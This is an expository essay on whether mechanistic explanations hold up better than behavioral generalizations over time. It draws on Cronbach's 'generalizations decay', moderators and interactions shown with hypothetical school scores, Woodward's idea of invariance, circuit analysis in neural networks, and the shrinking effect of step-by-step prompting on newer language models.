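# Whether mechanistic explanations outlast behavioral generalizations

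## Why behavioral generalizations decay, and what a mechanism is

A behavioral generalization is a statement about how people, animals or machines tend to act under given conditions, such as that pupils who study solved problems score higher on a later test. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and processes that produce such a regularity. In 1975 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that generalizations about behavior become less accurate over time, because the effects they describe depend on conditions that interact and change. One reply is that someone who knows why an effect arises also knows under which conditions it will no longer hold. The dispute began in educational psychology but matters just as much for research on artificial neural networks, where new models replace old ones within months and a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

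### Effects, moderators and interactions

Suppose a school gives some pupils a sheet of solved algebra problems before a test and gives the others nothing. The average scores here are hypothetical.

| Pupils and test | Without the sheet | With the sheet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, no time limit | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Advanced pupils, no time limit | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| Beginners, time limit | 40 | 48 | +8 |
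| Advanced pupils, time limit | 75 | 77 | +2 |

An effect is the difference that a change makes to an outcome. If the school reports that the sheet raises beginners' scores by 20 points, without explaining why, it has an effect-level finding. A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. Experience is a moderator here, since the sheet helps beginners but lowers advanced pupils' scores by 5 points. Statisticians call this an interaction between the sheet and experience, or "effect modification" (University of Melbourne, *Understanding two-way interactions*). The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects, which is 20 − (−5) = 25 points when there is no time limit.

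With a time limit, the same gap shrinks to 8 − 2 = 6 points. The influence of experience therefore depends on the time limit. This is a higher-order interaction, in which the influence of one moderator depends on one or more others. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) define a three-way interaction as what remains after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pairwise interactions, so a researcher who looks only at pairs of factors will miss it.

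Moderators alone can make a true finding inaccurate over time. If *p* is the share of beginners in the school, the average effect of the sheet without a time limit is 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 5. With equal numbers of beginners and advanced pupils, the sheet raises the average by 7.5 points. Ten years later, after primary schools have started to teach algebra, only one pupil in ten is a beginner and the sheet lowers the average by 2.5 points. The average effect has changed sign even though beginners and advanced pupils each respond exactly as they did before. From here on, "decay" means a generalization's loss of accuracy as the conditions or systems it describes change.

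A school that had recorded its pupils' experience could have predicted the reversal. A moderator that never varied during the original study is harder to anticipate. If every pupil had worked without a time limit, the data would have contained no sign that time limits mattered.

### From Cronbach's interactions to decay

Cronbach was at first optimistic about interactions. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Cronbach (1957) complained that the field had split in two. Experimenters compared treatments and counted differences between people as error, while correlational psychologists measured those differences and counted variation in treatment as error. Neither group looked for interactions, although these have obvious practical value. In the school with equal numbers of beginners and advanced pupils, handing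 the sheet to everyone raises the average score by 7.5 points, while handing it only to beginners raises it by 10.

The address drew on a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Böhm showed some children a sound film about a small boy and a toy elephant at the zoo, and gave matched groups the text of the soundtrack to read. Average comprehension hardly differed between the groups. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text (a correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked the children perfectly by how much they learned). Cronbach said the reason was still unexplained. He wanted psychologists to replicate and explain such results, and then build them into "a network of laws which permits prediction".

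According to *Lee J. Cronbach*, a short memoir by a former student (Shavelson, 2009), Cronbach and a colleague, Richard Snow, then spent about ten years looking for interactions between aptitudes and teaching methods, and found almost none that several studies confirmed. A test of spatial ability, for instance, might or might not predict how well pupils learned from lessons full of diagrams. The strongest pattern was that students with higher general ability benefited from having to organize material themselves, while weaker students benefited from tightly structured teaching.

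Cronbach (1975), in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion than a run of failed replications might seem to justify. In a first-order interaction, one trait modifies the effect of one treatment. Cronbach argued that a third condition can modify that interaction, a fourth can modify the third, and so on, with no natural place to stop. Shavelson recalls the image of a hall of mirrors. Some interactions also changed quickly, and others held only in a particular setting. Cronbach therefore concluded that "generalizations decay", the phrase for which psychologists remember the paper.

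Cronbach considered people part of the natural world and did not claim that their behavior is lawless, but he concluded that "we cannot store up generalizations and constructs for ultimate assembly into a network". He was withdrawing his promise of 1957 almost word for word. If the first finding no longer holds by the time the tenth comes in, the ten can never be combined into one theory. That left social scientists to "pin down the contemporary facts" in each generation. Shavelson, who admired Cronbach and worked with him until hours before his death, confesses to either disagreeing with this conclusion or being afraid to believe it.

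The social psychologist Kenneth Gergen similarly argued that psychology is a kind of history because its findings do not stay stable. Schlenker, quoted in *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, replied that Gergen misunderstood science and showed "undue pessimism".

Research on ability tests gives some support to each camp. *Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) pooled studies that had tested people's abilities once and then measured their performance several times. The correlation between test and performance usually fell as the gap grew. After statistical corrections, it fell by a median of 0.29 from the first performance measurement to the last, a large loss for correlations of this kind. Only performance in law school was a possible exception. Yet the paper also notes that earlier reviews had found the tests' accuracy varied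 little between workplaces, after allowing for sampling error and similar artifacts. Shavelson likewise reports that a measure of general ability predicted how well American military recruits did their jobs, whatever their specialty. So a finding can hold across settings and still weaken over time. This decline differs somewhat from the one Cronbach described, since it occurs within the careers of the same people and needs no change in society. The proposed causes include changes in people's abilities and in what a task demands as people practice it.

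More recently, Mandel (2024), in *Is generalization decay a fundamental law of psychology?*, observes that generalizations grow stronger in the traditional sciences and weaker in psychology, and suggests treating this weakening as a law-like fact about behavior rather than a failure. Mandel gives two reasons. The first is that human behavior is metastable, meaning it can settle into one pattern for a long time and then shift to another. The second is that all the data psychologists have ever collected come from a small fraction of the time humans have existed.

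The first reason is stronger. If behavior really does tip from one pattern to another, better experiments will not prevent some sound findings from expiring. The short record supports only the weaker claim that psychologists cannot yet tell which findings those are. A law of decay would also be much more useful if it included a rate, since merely expecting findings to weaken doesn't help psychologists choose which to check first. It is also unclear whether the law would cover explanations as well as the regularities they explain.

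### Mechanisms and accounts of mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of parts and operations organized to produce an effect. In the algebra example, the parts might be a pupil's limited working memory, stored knowledge and the text on the sheet. The operations would include reading, recalling a rule and searching for the next step. The organization matters because searching and learning compete for the same working memory. A solved problem spares the beginner the search and leaves room to learn the method, but an advanced pupil who already knows the method has to read text they don't need.

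That story is a mechanistic account, meaning a claim about which mechanism produces the effect. It may be wrong. If the beginners memorized a solution that turned up again in the test, the 20-point effect is still real, and finding this out changes nothing in the pupils' heads, but we have to drop the account. The account may also be correct for this school while beginners elsewhere gain the same 20 points through a different mechanism.

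People who hold that mechanisms outlast behavioral findings may mean either of two things, which they do not always separate. They may mean that a mechanism stays the same while its effects vary, or that researchers' beliefs about the mechanism last longer than their beliefs about its effects. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a mechanism can be stable while everyone is wrong about it.

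With pupils, it is hard to find out which account is right because nobody can directly inspect and rearrange their working memory. Neural networks are unusual because researchers can read and alter every part of them.

### The parts of a network and how to test them

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of many layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for each position in the text, updates the list and passes it on.

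Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head assigns attention weights, which add up to 1, to that position and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions. For example, one head might put nearly all its weight on the last mention of a person's name, making the name available where the model has to produce it.

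A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behavior on some task. A proposed circuit is a mechanistic account of that behavior, and researchers have two common ways to test it.

- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution, typically by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If performance on the task collapses, the network was relying on that component.
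- **Patching** transplants a component's output from one run into another. A researcher might run the model on a sentence about France and on the same sentence about Italy, then insert one head's output from the first run into the second. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that head carries information about the country.

Both tests are interventions, so they give better evidence of causation than observing that a component is active whenever the behavior occurs. They can still mislead. Another component may compensate for an ablated one, so the ablated one appears to have no role in the behavior. Setting a component's output to zero may also give later layers an input so unlike what they normally receive that they fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

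A seed is the random starting point of a training run, so the same training procedure run with two seeds produces two different networks. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialized body of data. Weight decay, which is unrelated to the decay of generalizations, favors small weights during training. In its simplest form, each training step replaces a weight *w* with (1 − ηλ)*w* − η*g*, where *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, η sets the size of the step and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error therefore shrinks toward zero.

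### A finding about prompts that weakened

The effect of one popular prompting technique for language models has already decayed. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues reported large gains from telling models to reason step by step, without giving them worked examples. Practitioners call this chain-of-thought prompting, and it soon became standard advice. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that the instruction still helps, but far less than it did. The experiments used models of about 7 to 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so the decline cannot be due only to newer models being larger. The paper's explanation is that newer models already write out their reasoning without being asked.

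That is plausible, although part of the shrinkage could be arithmetic. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 percentage points. But this ceiling cannot explain why prompts sometimes make answers worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested three generations of models on grade-school mathematics problems, using an elaborate prompt meant to guard against common-sense errors. The prompt helped mid-tier models but hurt advanced ones, which began to read the questions too literally. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) also suggests that step-by-step prompting can become redundant or even disruptive in advanced models. The model is a moderator in the sense of the algebra example, because newer models changed the effect of the prompt just as better-prepared pupils changed the effect of the sheet of solved problems.

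A replacement generalization, that better models need such prompts less, also seems to have moderators. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* forecasts roughly this, with the best prompts becoming simpler as models improve. But in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), step-by-step prompting on a planning task improved the results of GPT-5-Thinking and worsened those of Gemini-2.5-Pro and the smaller GPT-5-mini, which more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification. If stronger models simply needed less help, GPT-5-Thinking should have gained less from the prompt than GPT-5-mini did. The success rates are not enough to identify the moderators.

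## The argument that explanations predict their own moderators

Success rates could not show why step-by-step prompting helped one model and hurt another. A researcher who knew what the prompt changes inside a model might have been able to predict which models it would hurt. The reply to Cronbach extends this idea to all kinds of effects.

The Stroop effect is a good example. People take longer to name the ink color of the word "green" when it is printed in red than when the word and color match. A common explanation is that practiced readers cannot stop themselves from reading the word, and its meaning competes with the color they are trying to name. If so, the effect should be absent in people who cannot read, and in English speakers shown Hungarian color words they don't know. Both predictions follow from the explanation before anyone runs the experiments, but neither can be found in a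 table of past results from English-speaking students.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Identifiable parts produce the effect.
2. Those parts need certain conditions in order to work, and these conditions are the effect's moderators. An account of the parts therefore implies what the moderators are.
3. The parts are invariant over a wider range than the effect. They go on working in the same way in places where the effect shrinks, vanishes or reverses.
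4. Researchers can check the parts in a new system without measuring the effect there again.

If all four are true, an account of the parts is still useful after the finding about the effect no longer holds. In the Stroop case, the parts are a reading process and a color-naming process that compete for the same response. A psychologist can predict whether a new group of people will show the effect by giving them a reading test, without running the Stroop task.

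Donkin, Szollosi and Bramley (2022) briefly defend the idea behind this argument in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories*, a reply to a paper on psychology's "generalizability crisis". They hold that psychologists can generalize only from a theory that explains what is general in a phenomenon, not from repeated observations of it in many settings. If they are right, the reading account of the Stroop effect is a better reason to expect the effect in a new group than any number of earlier experiments. They argue that past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know different things. They want psychologists to study how people create and apply new representations of their surroundings. In the algebra example, the sheet's average effect reversed when primary schools began to teach algebra,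 but the pupils' ability to learn a method from a solved problem did not change.

The argument applies only to theories specific enough to rule out some results, because a theory that can fit any result doesn't predict where an effect will fail. Rival theories can also predict different scopes for the same effect, so psychologists have to choose between them before they can say how far it generalizes. This is true even of the Stroop effect, whose explanation psychologists have revised more than once.

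The first restriction is easy to violate without noticing. The working-memory account of the algebra sheet implies that beginners gain more than advanced pupils. But in the hypothetical scores, advanced pupils lost 5 points without a time limit and gained 2 with one, which the account gives no reason to expect. A defender could add that the sheet reminds these pupils of a method they would otherwise spend time recalling. If the time limit had increased their loss instead, the defender could have blamed distraction.

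### What invariance means

Premise 3 uses the notion of invariance, which the philosopher James Woodward (2000) developed in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. A generalization is invariant if it describes how one variable changes with another and would continue to hold under some range of interventions. Woodward argues that invariant generalizations can explain even if they have exceptions. This accounts for how fields such as psychology sometimes explain things with few if any exceptionless laws, which many philosophers thought explanations required.

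An intervention on X, in this sense, is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Giving a drug to the healthier patients in a trial does not qualify, because they would have recovered more often anyway. Nor does giving it to patients who know they are getting it, because hope alone may help them. Woodward also discusses a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low pressure causes both. If someone picks readings with a random number generator and fixes the needle at each one, the readings will no longer match the storms. The relationship between them was therefore not invariant and cannot explain the weather.

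Invariance comes in degrees, and a relationship can be invariant within one domain and break down outside it. Woodward illustrates this with changes in background conditions in a later essay, *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would kill them in almost any weather and whatever their income. Dropping a piece of paper from a tall building may cause it to land on a certain spot in the street, but it would have landed elsewhere if the wind had been slightly different. Woodward calls the more invariant relationships more "exportable" to new situations.

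This definition does not favor mechanisms over effects. The relationship between the algebra sheet and beginners' scores is also invariant to some degree, since the gain would remain if the school handed out the sheet at random. Premise 3 adds the claim that the relationships among the parts hold across more background conditions than the relationship between the sheet and the scores. Defenders of the premise have to show that claim case by case.

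### Mapping effects without explaining them first

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, assume the opposite, that theories of human behavior are rarely precise enough to predict which conditions matter. Their main example is a century of research on whether a group outperforms the same number of people working alone. In some studies it does, because members divide the effort, share information and correct each other's errors. In others, members loaf, conform or quarrel, and the group does worse. Researchers have dozens of hypotheses about this but cannot combine them, because each experiment tested one or two and fixed the other conditions differently.

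The proposed remedy is to list every condition that might matter, treat each as one dimension of a "design space", and run experiments at many points in that space. A statistical model then predicts the results at untested points, and researchers correct it as new results come in. With *D* yes-or-no conditions there are 2<sup>*D*</sup> possible experiments, so 20 conditions give more than a million. The research on groups suggests about 50 conditions. Mandel, in *Is generalization decay a fundamental law of psychology?*, points out that this makes over a quadrillion combinations, and that psychologists have no theory of what order of interaction they would need to reach before generalizations stopped decaying. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that in some domains no point in the space may be informative about any other, but they would rather find that out than assume otherwise.

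Broad sampling has already corrected at least one explanation. In 2015 Reuss and colleagues reported that a cue to favor speed or accuracy changed people's responses even when a masking image kept them from noticing it. Baribault and colleagues then randomized 16 features of the experiment across nearly 5,000 very small experiments, and found that the cue made a difference only in conditions where people could consciously see it. The original explanation, that the cue worked unconsciously, had implied the wrong scope.

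A second case, prospect theory, provides only weak evidence against mechanistic explanations, because the theory is mainly a mathematical description of people's choices, with little about the parts that produce them. According to the theory, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. Peterson and colleagues collected choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and found that neither tendency is uniform. A model that let both vary smoothly across the gambles predicted choices better. The conditions that mattered included how variable the outcomes were and whether a gamble involved only losses.

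Baron (2024), in *The elephant's other legs*, objects that finding an effect in some region of the space does not explain why it occurs there. Baron argues that experiments can only establish that an effect or a causal chain exists, that what researchers learn about a causal process will probably apply wherever that process exists, and that engineers can work out the rest by building and testing. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that so many causes influence human behavior that almost every plausible effect exists somewhere, to some degree, so demonstrating one more adds little. This is a good answer for bare effects but less convincing for causal chains, because the claim that a chain has several specific links rules out far more than the claim that X has some influence on Y.

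Kellen, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Against naïve induction from experimental data*, defend the older practice of testing a few factors at a time. Theories of memory, for example, link longer study to stronger memory traces and stronger traces to faster responses. These theories also imply which factors should not matter, and so what an experimenter needs to control. Kellen and colleagues remark that Newton's laws would hardly have emerged from a giant experiment that varied the shapes, speeds and surface textures of objects all at once. Almaatouq and colleagues concede that memory research is among the best cases for this practice, but note that a 2018 review cited by their critics calls it unrealistic to expect one theory to explain all the findings.

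Both sides agree that someone has to think of a condition before anyone can sample it. This gives explanations an advantage, at least in principle. For example, the reading account of the Stroop effect applies even to a language nobody has invented yet, since people who became fluent readers of it should also be slowed down by its color words.

### Objections to each premise

Premise 1 assumes that researchers can tell where one part ends and the next begins. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside neural networks, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) described this as a core open problem, because obvious candidates such as neurons and attention heads often don't match any clear function. In psychology, the more common difficulty is that several mechanisms produce the outcome together. Someone could fully understand loafing and still not know whether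 it will outweigh error correction in the next group. Baron acknowledges this and doubts that experiments can show with much generality which of two competing causes is stronger. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for effects that a single process dominates.

Premise 2 fits some theories well. When people first judge whether a quantity is above or below an arbitrary number, their estimate shifts toward that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Hoffman, Quillien and Burum (2024), in *The social sciences needs more than integrative experimental designs*, describe a model in which people start from the arbitrary number and move step by step toward more plausible values until another step no longer seems worth the effort. The moderators follow directly from this model, which implies that the bias should grow when people are rushed, distracted or poorly motivated.

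But an explanation implies only those moderators that act on the parts it describes. Hoffman and colleagues would replace the claim that groups outperform individuals with a narrower one, that groups do relatively better when a task demands more division of labor. The narrower claim may well hold across more laboratories, but it implies nothing about loafing or conformity, so it isn't enough to predict whether a particular group will do better than its members would alone. Explanations also imply the direction of a moderator's effect more often than its size. The school with the algebra sheet needs the sizes to know whether the beginners' gain outweighs the advanced pupils' loss.

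The most serious objection is to premise 3, and it applies Cronbach's argument to the parts of a mechanism. Working memory also has moderators, such as sleep and age, and the effect of sleep may depend on age. If effects decay because their moderators have moderators, the relationships among the parts should decay for the same reason. Explaining each part by smaller parts only repeats the problem.

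Premise 3 requires parts that change less than the effect does, not parts that never change, so the regress does not refute it. There is a simple argument that the parts often will change less. Suppose an effect needs five parts, each of which works in 90% of settings, and the failures are independent. The effect then occurs in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of settings, so each part works in more settings than the effect occurs in. The result reverses if the parts are substitutes. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an effect, and each works independently in 60% of settings, the effect occurs in 1 − 0.4², or 84%, of settings, which is more than either mechanism works in. This could happen with the algebra sheet if some beginners learn the method from it while others memorize a solution. So premise 3 is plausible where an effect depends on every part of a single mechanism, and doubtful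 where any of several mechanisms can produce it.

The regress also appears in research on neural networks. *FlyHack* (2026) tested mechanistic claims about a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the real fly's wiring. Even with this constraint, the circuits that met the study's criterion varied with how the researcher represented them and from one trained solution to another. The study concludes that a mechanistic claim should specify the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained solution for which it holds. These four conditions are, in effect, moderators of the explanation itself.

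One way to limit the regress is to describe the mechanism more abstractly. *Position* (2026), a paper on how networks change during training, cites work that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the neurons involved fluctuated considerably. *Position* concludes that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level where they are invariant. This is reasonable advice, but the more abstract the description, the closer it comes to restating the behavior, and a mere restatement implies no moderators.

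Hoffman and colleagues would instead end the regress at processes that do not themselves "beg for explanation". The anchoring model rests on the scarcity of mental effort, which is presumably true of any creature with a finite brain. Scarcity is a good place to stop because it holds under such a wide range of conditions. Understanding it well would not have been enough, since a well-understood part of a mechanism can still fail when conditions change slightly.

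Premise 4 holds for the Stroop effect because reading tests are easy to give and do not involve colored words. In other cases, showing that a new population shares the mechanism may require already knowing what researchers hoped to infer, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. Networks pose a similar problem, because researchers usually confirm that a head belongs to a circuit by ablating or patching it and observing how the model's behavior changes. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* calls the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioral approaches misleading. Checking a circuit in a new model this way also requires measuring the behavior, with and without the intervention.

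Reading attention weights without intervening avoids the extra measurement but gives weaker evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find the same bottlenecks in neuroscience and interpretability. Researchers in both fields can identify neurons, circuits and patterns associated with a behavior, but then struggle to infer a mechanism from them.

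### Three versions of the conclusion

These objections weaken some forms of the conclusion more than others. The strongest form is the fixed-mechanism version, on which mechanisms stay the same where effects change. It needs premise 3 in full. An effect that reverses between two settings while measurements of each part agree would support this version. For example, beginners and advanced pupils might have the same working memory and differ only in what they already knew. Networks that behave alike but compute their answers differently would count against it, as would an effect that reversed because another mechanism had taken over. A few cases either way would not settle much, since the claim is about what usually happens. Researchers would need to sample effects without regard to whether their mechanisms were already known to be stable.

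In the predicted-variation version, mechanisms may change too, but a good theory predicts when and how. Donkin and colleagues are closest to this version, because a theory of how people form new representations might predict how their behavior changes as they learn. For language models, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests what claims about a mechanism's stable features could look like. Such claims are useful because they can be wrong. For example, heads with a given function might always appear halfway through the layers, or emerge only after a model has processed 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) in training.

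Evidence for this version must come from forecasts that researchers wrote down before taking the new measurements, since almost any theory can accommodate a moderator afterwards. Those forecasts must also be compared with the forecasts of a statistical model fitted to the same earlier results with no account of why they occurred. Almaatouq and colleagues should welcome that comparison, because they judge theories mainly by how well they predict experiments nobody has run yet, including experiments unlike the earlier ones, and they allow the predictive model to be mechanistic. Hullman (2024), in *Some problems with zooming out as scientific reform*, thinks that causal mechanisms may well help predictions stay accurate under unfamiliar conditions, but that this is hard to establish until someone defines what makes a model interpretable. If the statistical model forecast new settings just as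 well, knowing why an effect occurs would add nothing to prediction.

The re-test version is the weakest claim: a mechanistic account at least identifies what to check again in a new system. This can be true even if the new system lacks the mechanism, as long as the checks reveal its absence. The four conditions from *FlyHack* could serve as such a checklist. The claim gains support if checks based on an account find failures with less work than measuring the effect again across many conditions. Effects that fail in systems that passed every check would count against it, as would checks that take more work than they save. The amount of work is a real concern for prompting techniques, because running a few hundred mathematics questions with and without an instruction is much easier than finding a circuit. Checking the mechanism first is far more attractive for a drug whose side effects take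 twenty years to appear.

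## How a mechanism can generate many interactions from few parameters

Three simple steps in a row produce every interaction that three conditions allow, so the long list of interactions that discouraged Cronbach doesn't have to come from a complicated process.

### Three steps in a row

Suppose a pupil uses the method shown on the sheet of solved problems only if they read the sheet, understand it and remember it during the test. Reading depends on whether the room is quiet, understanding on whether the wording is plain, and remembering on whether the test comes the next day or a month later. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 under the good condition and 0.5 under the bad one. No pupil knows the method without the sheet, so the sheet's effect on the probability of using the method equals the probability of completing all three steps.

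| Room | Wording | Test | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Plain | Next day | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Noisy | Plain | Next day | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Quiet | Technical | Next day | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Noisy | Technical | Next day | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Quiet | Plain | Month later | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Noisy | Plain | Month later | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.225 |
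| Quiet | Technical | Month later | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Noisy | Technical | Month later | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.125 |

When the test comes the next day, noise lowers the probability by 0.324 with plain wording and by 0.180 with technical wording. The two-way interaction between noise and wording is the difference, 0.144. When the test comes a month later, noise lowers the probability by 0.180 with plain wording and by 0.100 with technical wording, so the interaction shrinks to 0.080. The three-way interaction is 0.144 − 0.080 = 0.064.

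Someone who had only the table might conclude that the effect of noise depends on the wording, and that this dependence itself depends on the delay. Yet noise does the same thing in every row, which is to multiply the probability by 5/9. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale each bad condition subtracts the same amount:

ln *p* = −0.316 − 0.588 × (noisy) − 0.588 × (technical) − 0.588 × (month later)

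Each bracket equals 1 if the bad condition holds and 0 otherwise. All the interactions are now zero, and four parameters (a starting value and one number for each condition) describe eight cells. Four parameters would still be enough if some steps were more sensitive to their conditions than others.

The saving grows quickly with the number of steps. Ten steps with one condition each give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 cells, and a table of probabilities would contain 1,013 interactions, from two-way up to ten-way. Eleven parameters describe the whole table. A researcher could measure the cell in which every condition is good and the ten cells in which exactly one is bad, then calculate the other 1,013. Each added condition doubles the number of cells but adds only one parameter to learn, so a mechanism can in this sense stop Cronbach's proliferation of interactions.

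### Three ways to break the example

Noise might also make technical wording harder to follow. If pupils in a noisy room understood technical wording with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, while plain wording stayed as easy as before, the probability for noise and technical wording together with a next-day test would drop from 0.225 to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The four-parameter model's prediction would then be 2.5 times too high, but correcting it would take only one more parameter, for this pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, so even if every pair needed its own parameter, 56 numbers would cover the 1,024 cells. Cronbach's problem returns in full only if triples, quadruples and larger sets need their own parameters too.

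A second pathway disrupts this pattern more. Suppose that 30% of pupils learn the method from a classmate, whatever the conditions and regardless of whether the sheet works for them. Pupils can now learn it by either route, so the probability that a pupil uses the method rises from *p* to 0.3 + 0.7*p*. The best cell rises from 0.729 to 0.810 and the worst from 0.125 to 0.388. Noise multiplies the probability by 0.72 when the other conditions are good and by 0.85 when they are bad, so interactions reappear on the logarithmic scale. A researcher who doesn't know about the classmates would probably look for moderators of the sheet. One who does can remove the interactions by measuring the share of pupils who use the method without the sheet, subtracting that share and taking the logarithm of what remains.

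The most troublesome failure comes from a condition outside the model. For example, a second school might let pupils keep their phones, which the original school never did. In a quiet room, phones might lower the chance of reading the sheet from 0.9 to 0.6. In a noisy room, where pupils were already distracted, the chance might stay at 0.5. The best cell would then be 0.486 instead of 0.729, and noise would lower it by only 0.081 instead of 0.324. The new school's eight probabilities would still fit a four-parameter model perfectly, so the quality of the fit wouldn't reveal that two of the parameters had changed. The three-step account wouldn't predict the problem either, but it does suggest an easy check, which is to ask how many pupils in the new school read the sheet.

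### Interactions that depend on the scale

If taking logarithms can remove an interaction, researchers need a reason to prefer one scale to another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that response probability interests psychologists only as a sign of some underlying process. They therefore must specify how the process maps onto the probability before they can interpret an interaction.

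*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometers per hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 kilometers per hour, so there is an interaction in travel time but none in speed. The same can happen with memory. If recall eventually falls to nearly zero however well people learned a list, those who learned it better must lose more, so their larger loss does not show that they forget at a faster rate.

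An interaction is removable if some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores makes it disappear. Crossover interactions, in which an effect changes sign, are not removable, because no such rescaling can turn a gain into a loss. In the algebra example, the sheet helped both groups of pupils with a time limit, and a different scoring scale could make their gains equal. Without a time limit, it helped beginners but hurt advanced pupils, and no such rescaling can make those two effects equal.

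The three-step example gives only limited support to the reply to Cronbach. In a chain where each condition multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, a condition that lowers the probability in one row lowers it in every row, so its effect never reverses. Such a chain cannot explain cases like the step-by-step instruction that improved one language model's planning and worsened another's. A mechanism for those cases needs an additional feature, such as one route by which the instruction helps and another by which it harms.

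Removable interactions can also be artifacts of analysis. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* notes that interactions can appear or vanish depending on how the outcome is scaled, for example when it has a floor or ceiling. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that when the assumptions of common regression models do not suit the outcome's scale, the models tend to produce false interactions. Some of the interactions that discouraged psychologists may therefore not have needed an explanation.

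It would be a mistake, though, to dismiss every removable interaction as unreal. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) discusses data on lung cancer, smoking and asbestos:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

If the effects of smoking and asbestos added up, smokers exposed to asbestos would have a risk of 1.51%. If the effects multiplied, the risk would be about 5.8%. The actual risk lies in between, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. Whenever two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. But someone deciding whose homes to clear of asbestos first should compare differences in risk, which are 3.55 percentage points for smokers and 0.56 for non-smokers. The choice of scale for that decision depends on the goal, regardless of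 the biology of lung cancer.

The mechanism can determine the best scale for carrying an effect over to new people. In the classmates example, under good conditions, the sheet raises the share of pupils who use the method from 30% to 81%. In another school, where 60% learn the method from classmates, the sheet raises the share from 60% to 89%. The gain is 51 points in the first school and 29 in the second, and the ratios also differ. But in both schools the share of pupils who do not use the method falls to 27.1% of what it was without the sheet, because the sheet works for the same fraction of pupils who did not learn the method from classmates.

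Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, call this last quantity the survival ratio. They show that it is stable across groups if the treatment causes an outcome independently of the outcome's other causes, the treatment never prevents the outcome, and the share of susceptible people is the same in each group. The choice of measure can greatly change a patient's estimated risk. An Israeli study of a Covid-19 vaccine reported that vaccination multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For an unusually vulnerable patient with a 1% baseline risk, that ratio implies a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, implies a risk of about 1.003%.

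We can't tell from those two summary figures alone which prediction is right. The lower one follows if the vaccine acts separately from whatever made the patient vulnerable. If the same vulnerability also makes people react badly to the vaccine, the true risk could be much higher. Huitfeldt and colleagues raise this possibility for allergic reactions to penicillin, and advise researchers to adjust for signs of general susceptibility. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, show that the patient characteristics a researcher must take into account depend on the measure of effect, so any list of moderators applies to a particular measure.

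### Several mechanisms for the same table

Even a scale that removes all the interactions does not identify the mechanism. Pupils might draw on a single reserve of attention rather than complete three separate steps. Suppose they succeed with probability e<sup>−*L*</sup>, where the load *L* starts at 0.316 and each bad condition adds 0.588. This gives the same eight probabilities as the table. A researcher has to intervene to tell the two accounts apart. For example, noise that starts only after a pupil has finished reading should do no harm under the three-step account, but it could still drain a shared reserve.

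So a compact description does not require an explanation. A statistician who tried a logarithmic scale on a hunch would get the same four parameters and predict untested combinations of the three conditions just as well. With the three-step account, a researcher has a reason to try that scale before seeing the data and knows what to measure when the parameters change. That is a real advantage, but smaller than one might expect from the contrast between 11 and 1,024.

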